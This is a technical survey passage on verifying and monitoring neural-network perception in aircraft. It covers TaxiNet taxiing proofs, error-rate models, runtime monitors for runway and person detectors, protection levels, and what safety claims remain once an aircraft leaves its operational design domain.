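If the aircraft is 4 metres off the centreline and pointing straight ahead, the controller steers about 3° back towards it. At the taxi speed of 5 metres per second, this turns the aircraft by about 3° each second. The proof has four steps:

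1. Divide all combinations of position and heading into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimetres by half a degree.
2. For each cell, find the smallest and largest steering angles that any generated image could cause.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach in the next time step.
4. Repeat the calculation to see whether the aircraft could ever reach the edge of the runway, 10 metres from the centreline.

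The team proved that an aircraft starting anywhere across the runway's width stays on the runway if its heading error is reasonably small. If it starts within 10° of straight ahead, it reaches a small area near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The analysis was inconclusive for aircraft that start near the edge and point outwards, which probably do not have enough room to turn.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. To measure this limit, Katz and colleagues calculated the distance from each training image to the nearest image the generator could make. The images were usually close, but an exact match is very unlikely, so the proof strictly covers few, if any, of the 10,000 training images. The team also narrowed the range of the two extra inputs because values near the limits often produced odd-looking pictures. They left other weather and times of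 day to future work. The remaining assumption is that the camera will deliver only images like the generator's, which a pilot could not check by looking out of the window.

The combined network is still a test problem for verification software, including in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026). Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, try to make the assumption readable by using physical quantities, such as lighting, as the extra inputs to their image model. A proof over a range of inputs then also covers a range of conditions that people can name.

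Akinwande and colleagues trained a model with about as many parameters as Katz and colleagues' generator, and it reproduced unseen taxiing images with about a fifth less error. They proved safety results only for another problem, a car that brakes for an obstacle. For that problem they used an older image generator and resolved all 10,000 cells, including the 38% that the best previous method could not resolve. They say that they trained and tested their image models only on simulated pictures, and that no formal guarantee connects such a model to the real camera.

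### Replacing perception with its error rates

Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, avoided modelling images by replacing both the camera and the full-size TaxiNet with the network's measured error rates. They divided the cross-track error into five bands, each 3.2 metres wide, and the heading error into three bands of about 23°. They then ran the network on 11,108 images from Boeing with known positions. The table gives the results for heading.

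| True heading | Reported left | Reported straight | Reported right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 95.7% | 4.3% | 0% |
| Straight | 30.4% | 67.5% | 2.1% |
| Right | 10.7% | 37.7% | 51.6% |

At each step, their model draws a reported position and heading at random according to these rates. The controller responds, and the aircraft moves by one band or stays where it is. A program called PRISM then adds up the probabilities of all the sequences that end in a violation.

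One such sequence shows how errors combine. The aircraft starts on the centreline, pointing straight ahead. The network reports the position correctly (probability 0.842) but the heading as left (0.304), so the controller steers right. The aircraft is now right of centre and pointing right. If the network reports it as centred (0.339) and pointing left (0.107), the controller steers right again and the aircraft exceeds the 35° limit. The probability of this sequence is

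$$0.842 \times 0.304 \times 0.339 \times 0.107 \approx 0.009$$

or nearly 1% within two steps. The bands are so wide that the figure says little about a real aircraft, but the method shows which errors matter most.

The team also added a runtime monitor that rejects an image when the values inside the network match patterns that had accompanied large errors. It accepted 82.1% of the images, and accuracy was higher on those, with heading accuracy rising from 70% to 76%. After a rejection the system takes another image, and after ten rejections in a row it stops. The chance of ten rejections is about 3 in 100 million if each image is an independent draw, as the model assumes. But glare that caused the first rejection would probably cause the next nine too.

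The method assumes that the images in service follow the same distribution as the test images. If they don't, accuracy may differ, because it can depend heavily on conditions such as lighting. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) divided the TaxiNet images into bright and dark ones, and found that the network reported the right heading band in 91% of the bright images but only 54% of the dark ones.

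Watson and colleagues then calculated the worst-case probability of a violation over 40 steps for an aircraft that very probably starts on the centreline and pointing straight. The probability was 3% in bright light and 55% in the dark. Pooling all the images, as in the earlier study, gave 31%, which is about ten times too high for bright light and much too low for the dark. They caution that the absolute figures come from a highly simplified model.

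They also derived a bound for light that changes unpredictably between bright and dark. For suitable starting positions, the probability of a violation is at most 31% in each 20-step stretch, so the bound over five stretches is 84%. This is too loose to support a safety claim, but developers do not have to predict the order of the conditions to use it.

Other follow-up work deals with the uncertainty in the measured error rates. *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification* (2025) describes a way to make the rates deliberately pessimistic and tests it on emergency braking. Scarbro and Mangal (2026), in *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents*, give each rate a confidence interval and use the intervals while the aircraft is moving, with TaxiNet as one of four test cases. Their software uses the network's reports so far to estimate how likely the aircraft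 is to be in each position. The intervals give a set of possible estimates, and the software allows a steering command only if the command is safe with at least a chosen probability under every estimate in the set. The guarantee holds if the true error rates lie inside the intervals.

The intervals allow for the limited number of test images, but a large change in conditions can still move performance outside them. An interval calculated from a few thousand bright images would extend only a percentage point or two either side of 91%, far from the 54% in the dark.

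### Calculating the weakest condition on the outputs

*Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) assumes nothing about the network's accuracy. It lets the network report any position at any time and calculates which reports would lead to a violation of the safety requirement $G$. The result is the weakest assumption, the least demanding $A$ for which $A \Rightarrow G$ holds, and it forbids only those reports. The aircraft stays safe if the network satisfies this assumption and can violate the requirement if it doesn't.

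A small invented example shows how the algorithm works. A taxiway has three bands (left, centre and right) with grass on both sides, and the aircraft starts in the centre. At each step the network outputs one band, and the controller steers the opposite way.

| True band | Network reports "left", aircraft steers right | Network reports "centre", aircraft goes straight | Network reports "right", aircraft steers left |
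|---|---|---|---|
| Left | Moves to the centre | Stays on the left | Goes onto the grass |
| Centre | Moves to the right | Stays in the centre | Moves to the left |
| Right | Goes onto the grass | Stays on the right | Moves to the centre |

The algorithm has five steps:

1. Combine the controller and the aircraft's motion in one model, allow any report at any time, and mark "on the grass" as an error.
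2. Work backwards from the error. If the aircraft is in the right band and the network reports "left", no later report can keep it off the grass, so the algorithm treats that report itself as the error.
3. Group the situations that a monitor could not tell apart. A monitor that receives only the reports has to allow for every band that fits them, so the algorithm forbids a report if it could lead to the grass from any of those bands.
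4. Place no restriction on sequences that can never occur.
5. Remove the error. The sequences that remain are the weakest assumption.

The answer depends on whether the assumption can refer to the aircraft's true position. If it can, the network must never report "left" from the right band or "right" from the left band. In the centre band it may report anything, because one wrong step still leaves the aircraft on the taxiway. If the assumption can refer only to the reports, the numbers of "left" and "right" reports must never differ by more than one.

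Păsăreanu and colleagues used three position bands and three heading bands for TaxiNet. Their model of the controller and the aircraft had 99 states, and the assumption, which constrained only the reports, had 7. With 101 position bands, the model had 92,709 states and the assumption had 301. A laptop calculated this larger assumption in 82 seconds.

The team also used the aircraft's true position to work out a rule for individual images. If the aircraft is at least 2.7 metres right of the centreline and pointing more than about 12° to the right, the network has three acceptable answers: "right of centre, pointing right", "centred, pointing right" and "right of centre, pointing straight". Two of them are wrong, but all three make the controller turn left. The team's industrial partner is using such rules to help write requirements for the network.

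The version that uses only reports amounts to dead reckoning, working out a position from a known start and the movements since. Its seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the aircraft can reach in the model. It therefore relies on the aircraft starting where it does in the model and responding exactly to each steering command.

Suppose the taxiway in the invented example is slippery and steering sometimes has no effect. After one report of "left" the aircraft may be in the centre or right band, and after a report of "right" it may be in any of the three. From then on the only permitted report is "centre", so the monitor would stop the aircraft the next time the network's report called for a steering correction.

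The method thus removes the need for assumptions about the network's performance, such as whether it works in the dark, because the monitor will stop the aircraft if the network's reports become dangerous. The calculation still depends on assumptions about how the aircraft moves, so it matters whether the surface is dry.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also used measured error rates to calculate the probability that the monitor would stop TaxiNet. This probability approaches 1 as the journey gets longer, though much more slowly for a more accurate network. A safe system of this kind may therefore need a fallback that can take over to finish a long taxi route, such as the run-time assurance architecture that other engineers have built for taxiing.

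The assumption is also only as strict as the requirement it is derived from. This analysis used limits of 8 metres and 35°. With three position bands, the centre band extends 2.7 metres either side of the centreline, so the model cannot represent Boeing's 1.5-metre limit.

### Conditions on the world and conditions on the outputs

These methods produce different kinds of conditions, and each suits different people.

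| Kind of condition | Example | Can the aircraft check it while moving? | Who can use it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| On the world | Daylight, dry surface, no crossing runway | Mostly, from a clock, a map and surface reports | Pilots, operators and regulators |
| On one output, given the true position | From the right band, never report "left" | Only with a second source of position | Developers, testers and regulators |
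| On a sequence of outputs | "Left" and "right" reports never differ by more than one | Yes, if the start and the aircraft's motion are known | Designers of runtime monitors |
| On error rates | The network reports a straight heading as left in at most 30% of images | No, because this takes many images with known positions | Safety analysts |

A pilot can decide not to use the system at dusk, but cannot act on a rule about which band the network may report. That rule is more useful to a regulator, who can trace it directly to the requirement that the aircraft stay on the taxiway. A regulator cannot do the same with a daylight restriction, because daylight is a proxy for the network working well, and TaxiNet failed on clear afternoons in full daylight.

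The easiest output conditions to check are those that don't depend on the true position. For example, one safety proof in the survey by Li and colleagues holds as long as at most a fixed number of measurements are missing in any window of a given length, and software can count the missing measurements as it runs. Checking conditions that refer to the true position requires another sensor. If satellite positioning is accurate enough to check every report, the aircraft could steer by it directly, and the camera would mainly serve as a backup.

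A safety case needs evidence that the network meets the output condition whenever the world condition holds. This is the conformance condition in Miao and colleagues' perception contracts. Nobody can derive it from the safety requirement, because it depends on how the network responds to real images. But testers can use the derived rules to decide which errors to count.

TaxiNet's published error rates show the difference this makes. When the aircraft is right of centre and pointing right, the network reports both position and heading correctly in only about 31% of images, if errors in the two are independent. It gives one of the three acceptable answers in about 74%, so ordinary accuracy understates how often the network's answers are acceptable. The other 26% are all dangerous, because in the model each one takes the aircraft past a limit at the next step.

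Developers could make the same count separately for each condition in the domain, such as bright or dark images and wet or dry surfaces. They could then enter the measured rate of dangerous reports for each condition in the risk budget.

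## How can an aircraft tell in flight that an assumption no longer holds?

A measured error rate applies only while flight conditions match those of the test. Haze can thicken halfway down an approach, and a gust can push the aircraft out of the cone of positions that the domain allows. A runtime monitor checks for such changes during flight and raises an alarm when it detects one. In the illustrative risk budget, domain exits that the monitor missed made up 83% of the total risk.

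### Three kinds of monitor

Dario and colleagues sort monitors by the evidence they use.

An operating-condition monitor compares measurements with the domain's written limits. For the runway function, software can use satellite positioning to calculate whether the aircraft is within 4° of the centreline. The rules are explicit, so engineers can verify the monitor much as they verify other avionics software.

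A familiarity monitor compares each input with the training data. For example, developers might calculate the brightness of every training image and build a monitor that flags any new image brighter than almost all of them, without using the network.

A model monitor checks for signs that the network is failing on the current input. It can use the network's internal values or confidence score, disagreement among several networks, or an implausible output, such as a runway that jumps across the image from one frame to the next.

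Many researchers call a monitor that uses the network's internal values an out-of-distribution detector. Dario and colleagues classify it as a model monitor, because an unusual internal value may come from an unusual image or from an error in processing an ordinary one, and the value alone isn't enough to tell which.

An input can pass one check and fail another. The table gives the results to expect for a runway detector.

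| Situation | Operating-condition monitor | Familiarity monitor | Model monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day, aircraft 5° to the side of the centreline | Alarm | No alarm | Usually no alarm |
| Desert runway, no desert images in training | No alarm | Probably an alarm | Depends on the network |
| Grease blurs the lens | No alarm | Probably an alarm | Depends on the network |
| Ordinary image, but the network places the far end of the runway 184 metres too close | No alarm | No alarm | Alarm, if it checks the runway's shape |
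| A hard landing has turned the camera by half a degree | No alarm | No alarm | No alarm |

The network may still find the desert runway correctly, in which case the alarm stops a landing unnecessarily. The misaligned camera triggers no alarm, and only a comparison with another source of position would reveal the misalignment.

### Unfamiliar inputs and wrong answers

Most research on monitoring has focused on detecting unfamiliar inputs, assuming that a network is reliable on data like its training data and unreliable on other data. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) argue in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* that detecting unfamiliar inputs is a poor substitute for detecting errors. They define a model's scope as the set of inputs on which it is correct, and want researchers to judge monitors by how well they reject inputs outside that scope.

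One of their examples is a network that sorts small photographs into ten classes. It classifies 93.7% of the original test images correctly. When the researchers brighten the images by a factor of two, accuracy falls to 80.4%, and at a factor of four it falls to 37.9%. There is no clear factor at which the images become unfamiliar. A monitor that rejected every image brightened by a factor of two would discard about four correct answers for each wrong one.

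The team also tested how much a perfect detector of unfamiliar images would help. They simulated one using labels that recorded each image's source, and tried it on 54 combinations of a network and a set of unfamiliar images. Some sets showed new kinds of object, some had altered brightness or blur, and some had been altered to fool the network.

In most of the combinations with new kinds of object, the perfect detector missed more than 7% of the network's errors. The missed errors were all on familiar images. New kinds of object should be the easiest case, because every answer about them is wrong by definition. The detector did worse on the other sets, where it also rejected many correct answers.

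The 7% figure probably makes the detector look better than it is, because unfamiliar images made up a large part of each test. For the network that is wrong on 6.3% of ordinary images, those images would account for about 6% of its errors if half of all images showed new objects, but 86% if only one in 100 did. A perfect detector of unfamiliar images would miss every error on ordinary images. A runway camera in regular service should be closer to the second case.

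Familiarity monitors are still useful when a safety claim has a limited scope, because they flag images very different from those in the test. The test results do not cover such images, so an operator has no evidence for the network's answer on them, even when it is right. Guérin and colleagues show that these monitors do not protect against errors on ordinary images. Those errors need a model monitor or a safeguard elsewhere in the system.

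### Three monitors on one runway detector

Dario and colleagues built one monitor of each kind around the same runway detector. They trained YOLOv5-n, a small general-purpose object detector, on 6,410 synthetic LARD images of 22 runways, all from inside the landing cone. They validated it on another 1,458 images of five other runways and tested it on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 further runways, each showing one runway.

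The operating-condition monitor checked only the landing cone, because LARD has no weather records. It used the exact position stored with each image, so sensor errors did not affect it. The familiarity monitor checked brightness, colour saturation, edges and entropy. For the model monitor, the team recorded the values in the network's last layer for every correct detection in training, grouped similar ones and drew a box around each group. At run time, the monitor flags a detection whose values fall outside all the boxes.

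The team counted an image as wrong if the network missed the runway or reported one that was not there. A detection counted only if the area shared by the predicted and true boxes was at least 70% of the area they covered together, which is a strict standard. The network was wrong on 20.2% of images. (It also missed 21.9% of runways, which should make the first figure slightly higher, but the difference is too small to affect the comparison.)

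The first three columns of figures in the table show the team's measures (safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost) as percentages of all test images. The last column is derived from them.

| Monitors in use | Wrong and rejected | Wrong but accepted | Right but rejected | Error rate among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 20.2 | 0 | 20.2 |
| Operating conditions | 4.6 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 19.6 |
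| Familiarity | 4.1 | 16.1 | 15.0 | 19.9 |
| Model | 4.0 | 16.2 | 6.6 | 18.1 |
| Operating conditions and familiarity | 7.4 | 12.7 | 27.5 | 19.5 |
| Operating conditions and model | 7.4 | 12.7 | 20.3 | 17.6 |
| Familiarity and model | 7.1 | 13.1 | 20.2 | 18.0 |
| All three | 9.7 | 10.5 | 31.1 | 17.7 |

Together the monitors rejected about half of the wrong answers, and their combined gain was about three-quarters of the sum of their individual gains. Dario and colleagues conclude that the three kinds of monitor complement one another but reject too many correct answers for use in a safety-critical system.

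The last column suggests that the three monitors together did only a little better than chance. They rejected 41% of all images and caught 48% of the errors, while rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught 41% of them. Monitors that rejected images at random would also complement one another, since each would reject different images. On its own, only the model monitor clearly did better than chance. The network was wrong on 22% of the images outside the cone and 20% of those inside, so whether an image was inside the cone had little to do with whether this network failed.

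The second experiment gives better evidence that the monitors do different jobs. The team degraded the test images in five ways, each at three levels of severity. The operating-condition monitor could not respond, because the recorded positions stayed the same. The table shows some of the results, again as percentages of all images.

| Degradation | Network wrong | Familiarity monitor: wrong rejected / right rejected | Model monitor: wrong rejected / right rejected |
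|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy fog | 29.3 | 28.1 / 66.6 | 8.0 / 9.0 |
| Light noise | 31.9 | 31.9 / 67.9 | 3.9 / 11.4 |
| Heavy noise | 81.6 | 81.6 / 18.4 | 4.7 / 8.5 |
| Medium frosted blur | 38.6 | 6.0 / 13.4 | 6.2 / 10.8 |

The familiarity monitor rejected nearly every foggy or noisy image, including many that the network handled correctly. The team considers this acceptable because such images should be rare. Fog is also outside LARD's domain, so an alarm is the right response even when the network's output is correct.

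Under heavy noise, the model monitor was worse than chance, rejecting nearly half of the right answers but only 6% of the wrong ones. This is probably because it examines the values behind each detection, so it has nothing to examine when the network finds no runway. Under frosted blur, the two monitors together caught only 11.2 of the 38.6 percentage points.

### A person detector over a landing site

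Monitors in a real aircraft have to work from sensors instead of stored positions. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of this at the German Aerospace Center (DLR). In the test scenario, an air taxi must not land if anyone is standing on the landing site. A six-rotor drone represented the taxi, with a downward-facing camera and a small neural network that draws a box around each person.

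The team set the network's limits from the available training data and engineering judgement. They are narrower than the limits for the whole drone.

| Condition | Limit for the drone | Limit for the network | How the drone measures it | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Height above ground | 0 to 100 m | 20 to 50 m | Satellite altitude minus the terrain height on a stored map | People look smaller from higher up |
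| Speed | 0 to 15 m/s | 0 to 10 m/s | Flight controller | Speed blurs the image |
| Camera angle | −45° to 45° | −10° to 10° | Flight controller | A tilted view changes a person's outline |
| Area | Cochstedt airfield | Four overlapping zones on the airfield | Satellite position | The background stays plain |

The drone's limits also require daylight and good weather, but no monitor measured either directly. A familiarity monitor checked the same four image properties that Dario and colleagues later used. A software switch marked the network's output as trustworthy only if both monitors agreed.

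In October 2022 the team made twelve flights, eleven of them over mannequins, which look much like people from above. Some flights broke the limits on purpose, for example at heights of 10 and 80 metres, at 15 metres per second, or with the camera tilted by 45°. The camera recorded 6,993 images, and the team labelled 587 of them, chosen at random, by hand.

Across all flights, 74% of the network's detections were real mannequins, and it found 51% of the mannequins. On images within the limits on height, speed and camera angle, these figures rose to 96% and 87%. Operating conditions therefore predicted errors far better here than in the runway experiment, probably because many of the excluded flights were well outside the limits. The comparison does not show that 50 metres is the right upper limit for height. Within the limits, the network still missed about one in eight mannequins, counted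 image by image.

For the last flight, the team stuck three layers of transparent tape over the lens. The flight stayed within the limits on height, speed and camera angle, so those checks gave no reason for an alarm. Brightness, saturation and entropy also looked much as they had on other flights. But the proportion of edge pixels never exceeded 0.01, whereas on the comparison flights it never fell below 0.1, so a threshold between those values would have caught the fault. The result covers one kind of blur on one afternoon, and the team chose the four image properties by asking experts which might matter.

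The team also demonstrated an aborted landing with mannequins on the landing site. The monitors were not connected to the autopilot, so the demonstration does not show that the drone could have aborted by itself. In the team's design, a warning light comes on when an image falls outside the domain, a counter shows how many images have done so in the last 30 seconds, and the pilot decides what to do.

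DLR has since moved to simulation to vary the conditions that stayed the same during the flights. In *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, Torens and Gupta describe a simulator with rain, snow, fog and changing daylight, which they plan to use to test monitors and refine the limits.

### Checking a position against the runway's known shape

A runway detector allows a stricter kind of model monitor because the airport database records the runway's exact size. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (Valentin, Katz and colleagues, 2025) adapts a method that satellite navigation receivers use to detect a faulty satellite. Receivers usually pick up more satellites than they need, so they can check whether all the signals are consistent with one position.

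Four runway corners give eight measurements, a column and a row for each corner. The aircraft's position and orientation have six unknowns, which leaves two measurements to spare. The check works as follows:

1. The network marks each corner and predicts a standard deviation for each coordinate.
2. The software finds the aircraft position and orientation that fit the four corners best.
3. It calculates where the corners would appear from that position.
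4. It adds up the squared differences, each divided by the predicted variance.

$$T = \sum_{k=1}^{4}\left[\frac{(\hat u_k-u_k)^2}{\sigma_{u,k}^2}+\frac{(\hat v_k-v_k)^2}{\sigma_{v,k}^2}\right]$$

Here $(\hat u_k, \hat v_k)$ is where the network marked corner $k$ in the image, and $(u_k, v_k)$ is where that corner would appear from the best-fitting position. If the errors are independent and follow the predicted bell curves, $T$ exceeds a threshold $t$ with probability $e^{-t/2}$. A threshold of 13.8 then gives about one false alarm per 1,000 images.

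In one image, the network placed the far end of the runway 184 metres too close. No aircraft position fits a runway that is 184 metres too short, so $T$ was large and the check rejected the image. When the team simulated the same mistake in all its validation images, the values of $T$ were clearly separate from the normal ones.

The false-alarm rate depends on how accurately the network predicts its own uncertainty. The team found that its network was slightly overconfident and suggests enlarging the predicted standard deviations by about 20%. Without that correction, a threshold of 13.8 would give about eight false alarms in 1,000 images instead of one. Daedalean's network was overconfident by a factor of almost three on runways absent from its training. If its errors otherwise followed the predicted distribution, the same threshold would reject about 44% of images of those runways. If a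 network overstates its uncertainty, larger errors pass the check.

Valentin and colleagues also identify a fault that the check cannot detect. If all four corners are wrong by the same amount in the same direction, they fit a slightly different aircraft position or orientation perfectly, so $T$ stays small. The misaligned camera produces almost exactly this error.

A passed check does not say how wrong the position might still be. Bruvik, Valentin and colleagues (2026), in *Protection Levels for Vision-Based Pose Estimation*, calculate a bound on the error, called a protection level, that holds with a chosen probability even if the check has missed a fault:

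$$PL = g\,\lambda + k\,\sigma$$

The term $k\,\sigma$ allows for ordinary noise in the position. In the other term, $\lambda$ is the largest inconsistency that the check could miss with the permitted probability, and $g$ converts it into the worst position error that such a fault could cause. The aircraft compares the protection level with an alert limit, the largest error that the operation can tolerate. If the protection level exceeds the alert limit, the system is flagged as unavailable, even though it may be working correctly.

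With four corners, the method covers only faults that affect a single corner. A mistake about the far end of the runway moves two corners, so the bound would not cover it, although the consistency check caught the 184-metre example. Covering such faults requires more reference points, such as the threshold markings.

The calculation also needs the probability that a corner is faulty. Satellite operators have years of fault records, but nobody has such records for runway networks. Bruvik and colleagues assume that each corner fails independently with the same probability, and leave measuring that probability to later work. Independence is a strong assumption, because low sun could easily cause errors in several corners at once.

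Another model monitor checks whether the network has found any runway features in the image. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) broke down a runway network's internal values into 512 recurring patterns. Some patterns appeared equally often in images from four sources and tended to match threshold markings, runway edges or the horizon. Others depended on the source and matched its colours or textures.

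The researchers then trained a simple monitor that uses only 34 of the patterns. Given one image with a runway and one without, it scored the one with the runway higher 96% of the time. The images without a runway were crops from the same pictures with all four corners out of frame. The test shows that the monitor can detect a missing runway, which is much easier than detecting a corner that is five pixels out of place.

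### Combining the results of several monitors

A safety claim usually rests on several assumptions, and confidence that each one holds can vary. In *Confidence Composition for Monitors of Verification Assumptions*, Ruchkin, Cleaveland and colleagues (2021) use monitors that each output a probability that an assumption holds. If a proof of safety needs two assumptions, the simplest way to combine their probabilities is to multiply them. For example, 90% confidence that the aircraft is inside the cone and 90% confidence that the lens is clean give 81% confidence that the proof applies.

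The researchers proved how far such a product can be off. Suppose that the two monitors' probabilities are wrong by at most $e_1$ and $e_2$, and that their outputs have variances $v_1$ and $v_2$. Under several conditions, including a form of independence between the assumptions, and unless the errors are very large, the average error of the product is at most

$$\sqrt{v_1 v_2} + e_1 + e_2 + e_1 e_2$$

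With errors of 0.05 and variances of 0.04, the bound is about 0.14. That is adequate for an early warning but far too coarse to support a probability such as 10⁻⁵.

They tested the method on a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline. One assumption was that the proof covered the vehicle's position and heading. The other was that the vehicle moved as the model predicted, which a jammed fin could prevent. The product scored 0.82 at separating safe from unsafe situations, where 0.5 is chance, and the better single monitor scored 0.80. On a simulated car climbing a hill, the gain was larger, 0.78 against 0.70.

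When the assumptions failed, the underwater vehicle stayed safe only 6% of the time and the car succeeded 18% of the time, so monitoring the assumptions was a good way to predict danger. In the runway experiment, however, the network was almost as accurate outside the cone as inside, so an alarm about the cone was a poor guide to whether the answer was wrong.

The independence assumption matters most when a claim needs only one of two things to be true, such as at least one of two cameras working. If each camera has a 90% chance of working and they fail independently, the chance that at least one works is 99%. If they always fail together because of a shared cause, such as fog, the chance is 90%. When a claim needs both things to be true, a shared cause means that multiplying their probabilities underestimates the chance that both are true. This error is safe but reduces availability.

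### Missed exits, false alarms and delay

Most monitors produce a score, and developers choose the threshold at which it becomes an alarm. *TRIM* (2026) reports results for a monitor of a three-dimensional object detector, though not in an aircraft. The best version raised false alarms on 24% of acceptable frames when set to catch half of the errors, 64% when set to catch 90%, and 76% when set to catch 95%. When set to catch 99%, every version flagged more than 90% of acceptable frames, so the detector would rarely be usable.

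The risk budget depends on the share of exits from the operational design domain that a monitor misses, and showing that this share is small takes many exits. By the rule of three, a monitor has to catch about 300 independent exits without a miss to show with 95% confidence that it misses at most 1% of them. Crews can deliberately leave the landing cone as often as a test requires, but they cannot produce 300 different haze conditions on demand.

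Some methods let the user choose the miss rate. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts an aircraft's state some seconds ahead and warns the pilot if the prediction resembles recorded states that led to failure. In its tests, the share of unsafe flights without a timely warning stayed below the chosen rate. Such a method needs at least 99 recorded failures to guarantee a miss rate of 1% without warning constantly, and the guarantee holds only if future failures resemble the recorded ones.

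False alarms should also be counted per approach instead of per image. A monitor that wrongly flags one image in 1,000 has a 42% chance of at least one false alarm over the 540 images of a 90-second approach, if the images are independent. If they are equivalent to only 30 independent images, as Daedalean's measurements suggest, the chance is about 3%.

Developers can reduce false alarms by requiring several flagged images in a row or by averaging the score over several frames. In the tests of *TRIM*, using eight frames instead of one reduced the false-alarm rate from 83% to 77% when the monitor had to catch 95% of the errors. The gain is small, perhaps because neighbouring frames contain similar information.

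Filtering also delays the alarm. An airliner approaching at 140 knots descends nearly 4 metres per second. Waiting for 12 flagged images at six per second takes about two seconds, in which the aircraft flies about 140 metres and descends about 7. But Daedalean's errors typically persisted for about three seconds, so collecting three roughly independent images would take about nine seconds. In that time the aircraft would descend 34 metres (about 110 feet), more than half of the minimum decision height on an ordinary instrument approach. An alarm that comes too late for the fallback counts as a missed exit in the budget, so a longer filter reduces false alarms but increases misses, just as a higher threshold does.

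### When the monitor shares the camera

Familiarity monitors and model monitors for a runway detector normally use the same image as the network, so none of them can detect what the image does not show, such as the camera's true direction. Visible faults can also affect the network and the monitors at once. In the test with medium frosted blur, the network was wrong on 38.6% of all images but on 41% of those that the two monitors let through. The network can thus be wrong more often on images that pass such monitors than on average, which makes a missed exit from the operational design domain more dangerous in the risk budget.

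Running the monitor on the same computer as the network creates a similar problem, since one fault can stop both. Torens and colleagues did not use independent hardware in their tests, though they note that certification would call for it.

A second camera elsewhere on the aircraft protects against a dirty or misaligned lens, but haze and low sun affect both cameras. A monitor independent of the image needs another source of information, such as a weather report or the aircraft's position from satellite navigation. Satellite navigation would also reveal a misaligned camera, because its position estimate would differ from the camera's. However, developers want the camera partly as a backup for lost satellite signals, and without those signals the aircraft also loses the landing-cone check and the position comparison. Inertial sensors can carry the last good position forward, but the error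 grows with every second.

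## What can still be claimed after an assumption fails in flight?

When an aircraft leaves the operational design domain, the claim about the network's accuracy no longer holds, because the implication $A \Rightarrow G$ gives no assurance once $A$ is false. Suppose the domain requires a visibility of 4 km and haze cuts it to 3 km halfway down an approach. The network may still mark the runway correctly, as the LARD detector did on most images from outside its landing cone. But the developers' measured error rate doesn't apply in these conditions, and they have no other rate to replace it.

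A monitor's claimed alarm rates can stop holding in the same way. According to *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026), a shift in the inputs may invalidate the calibration behind an alarm threshold even if operation remains safe. A threshold that gave one false alarm per 1,000 images in clear air might give fifty in haze, or miss errors it used to catch.

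Once an aircraft has left the operational design domain, the claim that it will finish the flight safely has to rest on something other than the network, such as a go-around, a radio landing aid or a pilot who can see the runway. Each of these needs its own evidence.

### What developers may claim in each state

Developers can write a scoped claim in advance for each state the aircraft may be in relative to the domain. No standard prescribes the five states below, but they follow from the risk budget, which separates domain exits that the monitor detects from those it misses.

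| State | What developers may claim | Evidence | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Well inside | The network meets its tested accuracy, and the autopilot may follow it | Test results for these conditions, and monitors that check them | Until a monitor reports a change or an inspection, for instance of the runway paint, expires |
| Near a limit | The same if tests covered the edge, otherwise a wider error bound or advisory use | Tests at the edge, and analysis showing that the fallback still works from here | While enough margin remains to raise an alarm and start the fallback |
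| Outside, detected | Nothing about the network's accuracy; the fallback keeps the aircraft safe | Tests of the fallback in the conditions that cause exits | Until the fallback ends, in a landing by other means or at a safe height |
| Outside, undetected | Nothing about this approach; only that such approaches are rare and seldom end in harm | Estimates of how often exits happen, how often the monitor misses them and how often a missed exit is hazardous | Until the monitor notices or the approach ends |
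| Back inside | The full claim again, after a check that the conditions have returned | Monitor readings over a set period, and a known cause for the exit | As for "well inside" |

An undetected exit from the operational design domain looks like normal operation to the crew. So when the monitor raises no alert, the full safety claim is likely, but not certain, to apply. With the illustrative numbers in the risk budget, it does not apply in about one in 100,000 such cases.

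### Weakening a claim in steps

When an assumption fails, a weaker claim can still hold. For example, a runway function might at first guide the autopilot to touchdown, then guide it only down to 200 feet, then only show guidance to a pilot who is looking at the runway, and finally give no output.

One way to choose between the steps is to use the protection level, the bound on position error that Bruvik and colleagues calculate. If the bound is 8 metres sideways, and the aircraft can tolerate an error of 5 metres at touchdown but 15 metres at 200 feet, the autopilot may follow the camera down to 200 feet but no lower. The network that Valentin and colleagues trained suits this use because it predicts an uncertainty for each runway corner in each image, so the bound can widen during an approach.

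Outside the domain, however, those predicted uncertainties are in doubt, since the network learned them from the same data as the corner positions. If an aircraft left the domain and relied on the network's own wider bound, that bound could still be much too narrow, as Daedalean's uncertainty estimates were on new runways. The evidence for a weaker claim has to come from tests in the wider conditions. Developers could, for example, test the network in the band around the LARD 2.0 domain and claim a larger error there, which would give them one domain inside another, each with its own claim.

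Advisory use also requires that the pilot can check the guidance against the view outside. That is a reasonable assumption if the aircraft has left the domain because the runway is wider than any in the training data. If haze caused the exit, the guidance is more likely to be wrong and the pilot is less able to notice the error, so removing the guidance from the display may be safer.

### When may the aircraft use the network again?

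Using the same threshold to stop and restart a function works poorly. If visibility hovers around 4 km, a function that stops below 4 km and restarts above it will switch back and forth, and each switch can disturb the aircraft and the crew. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, call this chattering and ask designers to prevent it. The usual remedy is to make the condition for restarting stricter than the one for stopping. For example, the function might stop below 4 km but restart only after visibility has stayed above 5 km for 30 seconds.

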